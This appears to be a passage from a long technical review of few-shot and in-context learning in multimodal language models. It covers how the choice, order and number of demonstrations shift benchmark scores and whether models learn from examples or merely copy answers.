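| 16 on the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |
| 16 on counting animal legs, with blank pictures | 28.4 |

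Plain shapes have no usual number, so demonstrations of counting them give no hint that an animal may be strange, but they produced about half of the full gain (11.4 of 22.3 points). The colour demonstrations included animals in the wrong colours, which should have signalled that the pictures were unusual, but they added only 2.5 points. A general warning about unusual pictures seems to explain little of the gain.

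A more specific warning, that leg counts may be abnormal, could explain part of the other half. Consistent with this, the 32B model's counting accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7.0 points, which could happen if the demonstrations had made it too likely to report an abnormal number. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to unreliable counting instead. In the blank-picture test, the model could still read answers such as three or five legs, but it did slightly worse than with no demonstrations. This is only moderate evidence against the objection, because blank pictures may themselves be confusing.

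The test that shuffled answers among the demonstrations used only the simplified images. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B version hardly changed (63.7% to 63.4%). The large model evidently used the link between each picture and its answer, not just the format. But the simplified images have no expected answer to contradict, so this test can't show whether edited demonstrations act as a warning.

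Other studies have tried instructions in words, with mixed results. Vo and colleagues told models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image, but neither instruction mentioned that the count might be unusual, and accuracy improved only marginally. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models, which scored 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Telling them that counts might be unusual made them rely more on what was in the picture.

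A warning alone can therefore have some effect. The decisive test would compare the question alone, the question with a warning, and the question with demonstrations on the same images. If the warning worked as well as the demonstrations, the plain zero-shot test would still have missed a real ability, but evaluators could reveal that ability without choosing any examples.

Demonstrations of altered animals don't help every model. Vo and colleagues found that the method failed with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which sometimes treated the answers in the examples as possibly wrong. Wang and colleagues think that earlier attempts like this one used too few demonstrations, with too little variety in the answers.

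### Hundreds of demonstrations

A few demonstrations may not strengthen a weak ability, but hundreds might. The main study of this dates from 2024, when long prompts had just become practical. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets with up to almost 2,000 demonstrations. Many of the datasets covered specialised subjects such as skin disease and satellite images. The accuracies (%) on five of them were:

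| Task | GPT-4o, 0 shots | GPT-4o, best | Gemini, 0 shots | Gemini, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 55.4 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 74.2 |
| Land use in satellite images (UCMerced) | 91.0 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 98.6 |
| Skin diseases | 34.9 | 53.6 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| Eye diseases | 31.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Whether a drug binds to its target | 50.0 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

The "best" columns give the score at whichever number of demonstrations worked best, which exaggerates the gains. Guessing would score 50% on the drug task. With 200 test questions, chance alone moves a score by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the highest of several scores could easily reach 55% without any learning. The 38-point gain on EuroSAT is far too large to explain this way.

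To measure how quickly each model improved, Jiang and colleagues fitted a line

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \text{accuracy}(0) + e \cdot \log_{10}(N+1)$$

where *N* is the number of demonstrations and *e* is roughly the gain from ten times as many. Gemini's *e* was positive on all ten classification datasets, and reached 20.6 points on EuroSAT. GPT-4o was less steady. On many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply at first and then recovered, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that examples do harm. On a dataset of pet breeds its *e* was −3.7, even though its best score was 11 points above its zero-shot score.

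One question about a skin image cost 84 cents with 350 demonstrations in the prompt and 0.4 cents with none. Putting 50 questions in the same prompt as the 350 demonstrations reduced the cost to about 9 cents per question.

The two open models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' results show that this is no longer true of open models in general. But their study uses at most 32 demonstrations and *TwinICL* at most 16, so neither updates the findings about hundreds of examples.

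### Learning from examples as an ability in its own right

Zero-shot tests can't show how well a model learns something new from examples, however well they measure vision. People often need this ability when a rule is easier to show than to describe. Zong and colleagues argued that answering questions about photos and writing captions are poor tests of it, because models can already do both and a few examples can't supply any perception or common sense they lack. They therefore built *VL-ICL Bench* from tasks that depend on the examples. Six of its ten tasks require a written answer, and the other four require the model to generate an image.

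In the task called operator induction, each picture shows two digits with a question mark between them. The question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which from the demonstrations. Suppose the query is 2 ? 7:

| Picture | Result if plus | Result if minus | Result if times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 1 ? 3, answer 4 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Demonstration: 2 ? 2, answer 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
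| Query: 2 ? 7 | 9 | −5 | 14 |

Without demonstrations, a model has to guess which of three operations the question mark stands for, and will be right about a third of the time. The demonstration 1 ? 3 = 4 fits only addition, so the answer for 2 ? 7 is 9. But 2 ? 2 = 4 fits both addition and multiplication, so a model that saw only this demonstration could reasonably answer 14, and the error might be due to the example rather than the model.

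Zong and colleagues tested 16 models on the six tasks with written answers. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, did best overall, closely followed by GPT-4V. In the table, "peak" means the highest accuracy (%) at any number of demonstrations:

| What the model has to learn | LLaVA-OneVision, 0 shots | LLaVA-OneVision, peak | GPT-4V, 0 shots | GPT-4V, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names for two kinds of object | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
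| Made-up words for "same kind" and "different kind" | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 58.2 |
| To count objects with a given property | 0.5 | 42.3 | 6.0 | 42.0 |
| The hidden arithmetic operation | 33.3 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 92.0 |
| The same, with each digit in its own picture | 38.3 | 47.8 | 36.0 | 74.0 |
| To read the words inside a red box | 48.5 | 51.7 | 39.3 | 50.0 |

The zeros at the top are by design, because no model can guess a made-up name. A fairer baseline for the first two tasks is 50%, the score a model would get by picking at random between the two words in its demonstrations. By that standard, LLaVA-OneVision learned the names almost perfectly, while GPT-4V's 58.2% on matching shows little learning.

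Zero-shot results were a poor guide to these scores. LLaVA-Next-7B did well on standard zero-shot benchmarks but was among the worst models here, probably because it was trained on one image at a time. The effect of adding demonstrations also depended on model size. With more demonstrations, the 72B version of LLaVA-OneVision improved on every task, but the 0.5B and 7B versions fell below the guessing rate on some tasks. An organisation that plans to adapt a model by giving it examples would therefore learn little from zero-shot scores about whether the model is suitable.

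Newer benchmarks test a broader range of in-context learning. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn a rule, a procedure or a pattern from teaching material and apply it to a new case. *UniICL* (2026) sorts the skills involved into six levels and covers both understanding images and generating them.

A low score on such a test can have several causes, because the model has to see the pictures, infer the rule and apply it. *TwinICL* helps to separate these steps, since each image task has an exact copy in text. Xue and colleagues found that six open models, given 16 demonstrations and no stated rule, scored on average 20 points lower on images than on text. But when the hidden rule was to reverse three neighbouring shapes in a row of seven, the models scored close to zero even on text, so vision wasn't the main obstacle.

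Few-shot tests can also miss abilities that a model has. On the five tasks that Xue and colleagues studied most closely, GPT-5.4 scored 59.4% on images when its prompt contained only demonstrations and the query. Telling the model to look for a rule shared by the examples, without revealing the rule, raised the score to 73.6%. Letting it reason before answering raised the score to 99.0%. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same two changes raised the score from 38.2% to 61.8%, and adding a caption that named the shapes in every picture raised it to 97.0%.

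## How far scores move with the choice, order and number of examples

Some of the earliest evidence that examples can move a score comes from text models. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and placed them before a new sentence that the model had to label. They tested all 24 possible orders of the four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

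An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3. Adding more examples raised accuracy but left most of the spread between orders.

Bad orders mostly failed by making the model give nearly the same answer to everything. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model write new sentences of its own and label them under each order *m*, then computed the entropy

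$$H_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

where $p_m^v$ is the share of the sentences that received label *v*. Entropy is highest when the model uses all labels equally often. With the largest GPT-2, choosing high-entropy orders raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tasks where the true answers are roughly balanced, as they were here.

Larger models gave steadier scores, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. *Order Matters* (2025) separated the effect of order from the effect of selection in text models, and stresses that even good examples can produce poor results if they are badly ordered. Evidence on prompts with images is newer and more mixed.

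### From no examples to a few

In most few-shot tests, nobody has checked that the examples are useful. For *SMMILE*, Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked nine doctors and two medical students to write problems together with examples that should help to solve them. The benchmark has 111 problems about images such as mammograms and MRI scans, each with 2 to 19 examples (3.65 on average). Fifteen models wrote free answers, which a language model judged, and also took a multiple-choice version whose options were the answers from the examples.

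These are the scores (%) of five models, with averages for all 15 calculated from the individual scores:

| Model | Written, 0 shots | Written, with examples | Multiple choice, 0 shots | Multiple choice, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 58.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 36.2 | 56.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 31.8 | 40.7 | 55.0 | 30.3 |
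| LLaVA-Med-7B | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.8 | 30.5 | 41.3 | 34.0 |

Rieff and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points on written answers. Calculated from the individual scores, the average is 6.7 points across all 15 models and 8.0 without LLaVA-Med-7B, the model whose score fell the most.

In multiple choice, the same examples lowered the average score by 7.3 points, and only three models improved. Examples probably help less here than with written answers because the options already list the plausible answers in the right wording. For written answers, only the examples supply that information. This doesn't explain why examples lower multiple-choice scores, but Rieff and colleagues suspect that some models can't handle long prompts that mix several images and texts.

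Five clinicians also graded the written answers, with two checking each one. By their grades, the average gain was only 4.2 points, and four models got worse. The clinicians gave some models that had seen examples much lower scores than the automatic judge did. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, scored 42.6% with the judge and 31.5% with the clinicians. Rieff and colleagues think the judge may accept medically inadequate answers because they match the examples in format and phrasing.

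*FewMMBench*, by Dogan and colleagues, tested 26 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 3,250 questions covering nine kinds of task, from recognising colours to working out the order of events. Four random examples raised the scores of the three base models by 36 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2-VL, for instance, rose from 36.2% to 79.1%. The 23 instruction-tuned models gained 0.4 points on average.

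Individual models varied widely around that last average. Eleven of the instruction-tuned models improved, eleven got worse and one stayed the same, with changes ranging from +7.3 points (a version of InternVL3-8B) to −6.7 points (the larger LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave). With 3,250 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.8 points, so chance alone can't explain the largest changes. Dogan and colleagues describe the gains as limited, which is right for the average, but adding examples to the prompt would shift a comparison between the two models at the extremes by 14 points.

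### Whether examples change the ranking

*SMMILE* reports that in multiple choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 6.4 points with no examples but trailed it by 16.8 points with examples.

The benchmark has only 111 problems, so each is worth 0.9 points. To estimate the sampling error, Rieff and colleagues recalculated each model's score 1,000 times, each time from 111 of its results drawn at random with repeats allowed. The scores of these two models had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the errors are independent, Claude's zero-shot lead of 6.4 points has a standard error of about 6.2, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's lead of 16.8 points is much more credible, with a standard error of about 6.7.

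The swing between the two settings is 23.2 points, with a standard error of about 9.1. This is fairly good evidence that examples helped GPT-4o more than Claude, but not that Claude was really better without them. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks from these figures, because 15 models form 105 pairs and this pair stands out among them.

On written answers, adding examples improved GPT-4o's score relative to Claude's under both graders, but the ranking reversed only under the automatic judge. With that judge, Claude led by 4.6 points without examples, and GPT-4o led by 13.7 points with them. When clinicians graded the answers, Claude's lead fell from 5.9 points without examples to 0.9 points with them, a difference of one problem.

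### Random and similar examples

*FewMMBench* found no average benefit from choosing examples that resemble the query, although such examples should work better than random ones if examples matter. Dogan and colleagues used CLIP vectors to retrieve the examples whose images and texts were closest to each query. With four examples, the 26 models scored 0.6 points lower on average with these than with random ones. The largest difference was 3.5 points, in favour of random examples.

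The same team had reported the opposite two years earlier. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning*, asked models whether a sentence correctly described an image. To find similar examples, they first took the 100 most similar images and then picked the examples with the most similar sentences. All ten models that could take examples did better with four similar ones than with four random ones, by about 3.7 points on average. These are the scores (%) of five of them:

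| Model | 0 shots | 4 random | 4 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 17.2 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Idefics-9B | 45.2 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| xGen-MM | 37.5 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.1 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Idefics2-8B | 72.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With random examples, OpenFlamingo-3B and Idefics-9B learned to answer in the right form but scored little better than guessing. Using similar examples instead raised their scores by 5 or 6 points. The two strongest models gained only 0.7 and 1.6 points.

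The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both tested Idefics2-8B, and similar examples added 1.6 points in 2024 and 0.4 points in 2026. The 2024 average is higher mainly because most of the models were older and weaker. Much of the benefit also comes from one task, deciding whether something is present in a picture. On that task, similar examples raised Idefics-9B's score from 59.2% to 81.0%, compared with gains of 1.5 to 6.5 points on the other six tasks.

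Selection matters much more when the answer is a number on a scale. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, estimate people's ages and rate photographs. They compared random examples, the nearest examples by image similarity, and examples from a learned selector. The selector is a small network that picks examples one at a time. During training, it received a reward whenever a new example reduced the model's error. The table gives the average error, so lower is better:

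| Task | 0 shots | 8 random | 8 nearest | 8 learned | Same 8 learned, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 6.10 | 14.86 | 7.61 | 7.05 | 6.51 |
| Beauty of photographs (1 to 10) | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Attractiveness of faces (1 to 5) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Quality of ordinary photographs | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Quality of artificially damaged photographs | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

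Eight random examples more than doubled the error in the model's age estimates. Choosing the nearest examples instead removed most of the added error, but the model still did better with no examples. Eight examples improved its ratings of the beauty of photographs, however they were chosen. Examples can show how raters used the 1-to-10 scale, whereas the model has already learned what a year is.

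No selection method was best on every dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing the examples most similar to the query suits subjective tasks, while learned selection suits factual ones. Their results fit this rule, but it remains tentative because they tested only five datasets and one main model. On ordinary photographs, eight randomly chosen examples beat both methods.

*UniICL* compares the effects of several changes on one scale. Its benchmark has 1,250 test cases, each with examples chosen to suit the task. The authors replaced these with random examples, or reversed their order, or mixed in mismatched ones. For *k* examples, they computed

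$$d(k) = \frac{100}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left|\frac{P'_m(k) - P_m(k)}{P_m(k)}\right|$$

where $P_m(k)$ is the original score on measure *m*, $P'_m(k)$ is the score after the change, and *M* is the set of measures. Taking absolute values keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. For the first two changes, the final figure is the average of *d* between zero and eight examples.

On tasks that require understanding an image, the scores of ordinary multimodal models shifted by 7.3% when random examples replaced carefully chosen ones, and by 1.8% when the order was reversed. For models that also generate images, the shifts were larger, at 17.2% and 8.5%. In both groups, the choice of examples mattered more than reversing their order. Scores might differ less between two random sets than between a carefully chosen set and a random one.

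### Order

*SMMILE* reports the largest order effect of these studies. Rieff and colleagues tested nine open models on the 69 of its 111 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the query, and rearranged the examples. Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last example had the matching answer than when the match came earlier, and up to 47 points lower when the first example had it than when the match came later. All nine models showed both patterns.

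Each of these figures is for the most affected model and comes from a subset where copying an answer can raise the score. A model that always repeated the last answer would score 100% with the matching example at the end and 0% with it anywhere else. The two patterns are largely the same finding, since when the matching example comes first, a different answer usually comes last. The test is good evidence that these models favour the last answer (recency bias), but it doesn't mean that an ordinary benchmark score could move by 71 points.

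Rieff and colleagues also built *SMMILE++*, which presents many of the problems with their examples in up to 24 orders, for a total of 1,038 prompts. On this version, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest on written answers, at 53.8%, compared with 46.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's multiple-choice score no longer rose by 9 points when examples were added, but went from 56.7% without them to 55.8% with them.

These changes may not come from the new orders, because the mix of problems changed too. Rieff and colleagues left out the problems whose examples don't directly support the answer. Each problem with four or more examples also appears 24 times, while each problem with two appears twice. GPT-4o's zero-shot score in multiple choice rose by 7 points from *SMMILE* to *SMMILE++*, which order can't explain because a zero-shot prompt has no examples. The error bars of about 1.5 points are also too small, because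 the resampling treated the 1,038 prompts as separate problems when they are rearrangements of at most 111.

Lee and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they shuffled the eight examples from their learned selector. They describe the errors before and after as nearly identical and conclude that the model is robust to order, but the last two columns of their table only partly support this. Shuffling reduced the error by 21% on attractiveness and 8% on age, and increased it by 16% on ordinary photographs and 6% on beauty. The average change is −1.4% because the rises and falls nearly cancel; ignoring direction, it is 10%. The selector's order is evidently no better than a random one, but the scores still changed. The paper gives no error bars for this test, so some of the change may be noise.

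*UniICL*'s figure of 1.8% is also a low estimate of how much order can affect scores. With eight examples, the test tried only two of the thousands of possible orders. Reversing the order has no effect on prompts with a single example, which slightly lowers the average.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how often an example gives the answer away. In *SMMILE*, picking one of the examples' answers at random scored 27.9% on the written problems, and seven of the 15 models did worse than that. When copying works this often, the position of the right answer among the examples matters a great deal. Copying is less likely to work for estimating ages, because a photograph of a 43-year-old woman is less often preceded by one of someone exactly the same age. In *FewMMBench*, models choose between listed options, so the correct option for a similar picture probably gives little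 information about the correct option for the query, which may be another reason similar examples didn't help there.

### The number of examples

More examples don't reliably give higher scores. Dogan and colleagues found no consistent gain in *FewMMBench* from using eight examples instead of four, and several models got worse. The decline was clearest when each example included a written chain of reasoning. In that setting, 25 of the 26 models scored lower with eight examples than with four, and the 4-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 fell from 70.1% to 46.0%. Reasoning makes each example much longer, so the decline may be due more to the length of the prompt than to the number of examples.

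In *SMMILE*, the five models that Rieff and colleagues examined most closely did much better on problems with two examples than without examples. On problems with more examples, the results were erratic and often fell below the zero-shot score. But the doctors decided how many examples to write for each problem, so the problems with two examples are different from those with six, and the harder ones may have needed more. A cleaner test is to run the same query with two examples and then with more.

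*UniICL* does this, with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples for nearly every task. The effect depends mostly on the task. The table gives the zero-shot score of two open models and their best average score at any number of examples:

| What the task requires | Qwen3-VL 32B, 0 shots | Qwen3-VL 32B, best | InternVL3.5 38B, 0 shots | InternVL3.5 38B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects and naming their attributes | 79.7 | 80.1 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
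| Following a style of caption or reasoning | 83.8 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Learning a new name for something | 24.0 | 63.0 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Working out a hidden rule | 41.3 | 83.4 | 41.5 | 73.7 |
| Judging beauty or spotting fakes | 68.8 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 64.1 |

The "best" columns again overstate small gains, and each task has only 100 cases, so differences of one or two points mean little. The gains of about 40 points are real, and they occur where the query can't be answered without the examples. On finding objects and naming attributes, the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B scored an average of 4.8 points lower with eight examples than with none. Ovis-U1, which also generates images, fell from 54.8 to 6.9 on the same tasks.

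Tasks of the same type also responded to extra examples in similar ways. The average correlation between their curves was 0.75, against 0.06 for tasks of different types, so a tester can't assume that the best number of examples for one task will suit a task of a different type. The steadier gains that Wang and colleagues at Princeton found with up to 32 examples also came from particular kinds of task, as did the gains from hundreds of examples on satellite images.

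### Irrelevant and misleading examples

Real pools of examples contain some poor ones. To imitate this, Rieff and colleagues added one unsuitable example to each problem in *SMMILE*. The average score of nine models fell from 24.9% to 22.7% when the example came from anywhere in the benchmark, and to 22.6% when it came from the same medical specialty. These are relative losses of 9.1% and 9.5%.

For any one model, a loss of this size is well within the error bars of about 4 points. The pattern across models is more convincing, since eight of the nine lost accuracy with a random example from the whole benchmark. The ninth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved with both kinds of unsuitable example. However, the models all answered the same problems, so the eight losses aren't independent results. An example from the right specialty did no less harm than a random one, which suggests that sharing a topic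 with the query isn't enough to make an example useful.

*UniICL* also found that scores depend on the choice of examples. Mixing mismatched examples into four-example prompts shifted the scores of ordinary multimodal models by 6.3%. The scores of BAGEL, which also generates images, fell by 3.7% at the mildest level of mismatch and by 20.4% at the most severe.

Correct examples of the right task can also do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the examples in a prompt but kept every answer correct. For instance, they might change "I can say … that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say …" and the label from positive to negative. A model that sees many such examples may treat the wording as a sign that the label should be reversed, even in ordinary sentences.

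With 32 examples, all edited to be unusual but still correct, Llama-3.1-8B's score on film reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered the score much less, apparently because the model could ignore examples unrelated to the task.

All these tests use text alone, so they are only indirect evidence about multimodal prompts. They are useful here because they include two model families from 2026, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. On film reviews, the edited examples hardly affected the largest model in either family, while the smaller ones still lost accuracy. The same was true of logic puzzles of medium difficulty, where the edits added distracting facts and changed the order of the premises:

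| Model | 0 shots | 8 ordinary examples | 8 edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-4 4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 91.7 |

The largest models had smaller gains to lose. Ordinary examples raised Gemma-4 31B's score by 1.3 points and Gemma-4 4B's by nearly 20.

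Qiu and colleagues also varied the position of the edited film reviews. With 28 edited examples out of 32, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 70.1% when they came first, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as recency bias in smaller models. But Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with the edited examples first (85.2%) than last (92.8%), and Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in the comparison, also did worse with them first. Recency bias is therefore not consistent across small text models, although all nine multimodal models in *SMMILE* showed it.

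### What an average effect leaves out

Even when average effects are small, like those in *FewMMBench*, many individual answers can change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly with each of two demonstration sets. If it gets 60 questions right only with the first set and another 60 right only with the second, it scores 70% both times, but switching sets changes whether 120 answers are correct. Such changes matter to a hospital that relies on the answer to one question, even if they may not matter to someone ranking models.

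Scores can vary more when every query shares one set of examples than when each query has its own, as with retrieval. With separate examples, some queries get better examples than others, but most of these differences cancel out over thousands of queries. A bad shared set lowers the whole score because it affects every query. Comparing average scores for random and similar examples doesn't show how much scores would differ between two fixed sets.

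To measure how much the choice of examples moves scores, a tester has to run several fixed example sets on the same queries, as Wang and colleagues did. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the spread in scores across their sets was about seven times as wide on counting animals' legs as on traffic signs. A tester with only one set could reasonably trust a five-point lead between two such models on traffic signs, if there were enough questions, but not on counting legs.

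## How examples bias answers, and whether models learn from them

Demonstrations can change a model's answer without teaching it anything. Suppose a model receives this prompt:

```
(photograph: black mug on a wooden table)
Question: What colour is the mug?
Answer: black

(photograph: white mug on a shelf)
Question: What colour is the mug?
Answer: white

(photograph: white mug in a sink)
Question: What colour is the mug?
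Answer: white

(photograph: blue mug on a desk)
Question: What colour is the mug?
Answer: blue

(photograph: green mug on a wooden table)
Question: What colour is the mug?
Answer:
```

The right answer is green. The examples could influence the model in at least five ways that involve no learning of a new task:

| Mechanism | What the model does | Effect on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Favours the answers nearest the end | A pull towards "blue" |
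| Majority-label bias | Favours the most frequent answer | A pull towards "white" |
| Copying | Repeats the answer of one demonstration, often the one most like the query | "black", because of the wooden table |
| Format imitation | Adopts the length and style of the demonstrated answers | "green" instead of "The mug is dark green." |
| Reliance on text over images | Uses the demonstrations' words and ignores their pictures | The same answer even if the first four pictures are missing |

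Recency bias and copying can push a model towards the same answer, as when a tester retrieves similar examples and puts the most similar one last. Imitating the examples' format usually raises scores, but a bias towards a particular answer helps only when that answer is right. If the model does answer "green", that isn't evidence that it learned from the examples either, because it could have named the colour without them.

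Researchers first described several of these effects in text models. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that text models overuse answers that come last in the prompt, occur most often in it, or were common in the training data, according to *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical images. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that text models benefit from demonstrations mainly because these show the possible answers, the kind of input and the format, and that it mattered little whether each answer was right for its input. *From Introspection to Best Practices* summarises this work but notes that later studies found larger text models can learn the link between inputs and answers even when it contradicts their training.

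### Removing the pictures

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses the demonstration pictures is to take them away. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, did this with Idefics-9B, which follows Flamingo's design. They drew the demonstrations at random from the training data, gave no instruction and averaged three runs. With 16 demonstrations, the effect depended on the task:

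| Task | Change to the demonstrations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | Pictures removed or replaced with random ones | Typically 1.2 to 1.5 points lower |
| Visual question answering | Questions removed | 3.5 points lower |
| Visual question answering | Questions replaced with random ones | 9.5 points lower |
| Captioning | Pictures removed | About 20 points lower, but still 31 above zero-shot |
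| Classification | Pictures removed | Only 0.47 points above zero-shot |

These differences make sense given what the text contains. Captions without their pictures still show how long a caption should be and what sort of words it uses. Class names such as "tulip" and "rose" are almost useless without the pictures, because they don't show which flower is which. In question answering, the query already states what the model has to find out, and the example questions and answers show the expected style.

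Pairing the captions with the wrong pictures also made the model default to the most common words and phrases in the dataset, and this effect grew with the number of demonstrations. The model was evidently sensitive to whether pictures and captions matched.

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* offers an explanation for why demonstration pictures have little effect on question answering. In Flamingo and similar models, special layers bring visual information into the text, but each word receives it only from the last picture before it. The query's words therefore have direct access only to the query's picture, and information from the demonstration pictures must reach them through the demonstration text. When the researchers hid the demonstration pictures, the model's final internal state had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to its normal state.

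This can't be the whole explanation, because the same paper reports a similar pattern in Qwen-VL, which lacks this design. The paper also found that captioning scores barely depended on the demonstration pictures, which seems to contradict Baldassini and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a small loss, since a model can lose 20 CIDEr points and still keep most of its score.

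*From Introspection to Best Practices* applied the test to a wider range of tasks. With four demonstrations, the 80-billion-parameter version of Idefics did about as well on two sets of medical questions when the demonstrations had no pictures. But when it extracted named pieces of information from images full of text, removing or replacing the demonstrations' pictures lowered its accuracy, sometimes to well below the zero-shot score. Adding visual noise to them made little difference, so the model was using their content.

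If the score doesn't change in this test, the model didn't need the demonstration pictures for that task, though it may still be able to use them.

### Voting and copying

Baldassini and colleagues then replaced the random demonstrations with ones retrieved using the RICES method. This added 2 to 5 points on most question-answering datasets and 10 to 50 points on classification.

To see how much of the classification gain came from the model, they built a rival that had no language model at all. It retrieves the same demonstrations and lets them vote, with more similar ones counting for more. Each possible answer *R* receives the total

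$$V(R) = \sum_{i\,:\,R_i = R} e^{S_{iq}}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer of demonstration *i* and $S_{iq}$ is its similarity to the query *q*. The answer with the highest total wins. Suppose the query is a photograph of a rose and retrieval returns these three examples:

| Demonstration | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tulip | 0.9 | 2.46 |
| Rose | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| Rose | 0.7 | 2.01 |

"Rose" wins by 4.24 to 2.46, although the most similar picture shows a tulip. The formula weights similarity only mildly, so in practice it is close to a plain majority vote. When only pictures are compared, similarity can't exceed 1, so no single demonstration can weigh more than 2.72. Two examples with the same answer therefore always outweigh a single rival if both have similarities above 0.31.

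On classification, a vote among the retrieved demonstrations' answers did about as well as Idefics-9B given the same demonstrations. When Baldassini and colleagues spread the answers evenly among the demonstrations, both the vote and the model did worse. They concluded that the model relies on the mix of answers in the prompt instead of learning the task.

Their evidence is suggestive, but two methods can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. A stricter test would check whether the model gives the same wrong answer when the vote is wrong. Even so, the vote is a useful baseline. If a model with retrieved demonstrations can't beat it, the score should be attributed to the retrieval system.

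On captioning and question answering, voting did worse than the model with random demonstrations, so it doesn't explain the results there. Baldassini and colleagues found signs of a looser kind of copying. When they selected demonstrations whose answers were closest to the correct one, scores rose well above those with ordinary retrieval, though a real tester couldn't select this way without already knowing the answer. Similar pictures and questions seem to help largely because they tend to come with similar answers.

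They also counted how often the model's output exactly matched a demonstration's answer, leaving out "yes" and "no". In question answering with retrieved demonstrations, the output matched the last demonstration's answer in 12% of cases, however many demonstrations there were. In captioning, the figure fell from 24% with four demonstrations to 4% with 32. Exact matches were extremely rare with random demonstrations, so the 12% doesn't apply to few-shot tests in general.

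Some of these matches were probably correct answers and not copies, because the last demonstration was also the most similar one. To separate copying from correct answers, Baldassini and colleagues put the most similar demonstration first. The model then repeated the last answer less often, but still favoured recent answers over those from more similar demonstrations, which suggests recency bias. *SMMILE* found the same bias in nine other models when it tested example order.

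### Changing the answers

A tester can also keep the pictures in the examples but replace the correct answers with false ones. If a model learns from the examples how pictures and answers are related, the false answers should lower its accuracy.

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* compares two kinds of false answers in demonstrations. Replacing the answers with random English words reduced scores to almost zero, while replacing each one with another answer to the same question made little difference. If a picture shows three books and the demonstration gives the number as five, it is wrong but still shows that the answer should be a number. These results are similar to what Min and colleagues found in text models, and they fit imitation of the answer format better than learning from the examples.

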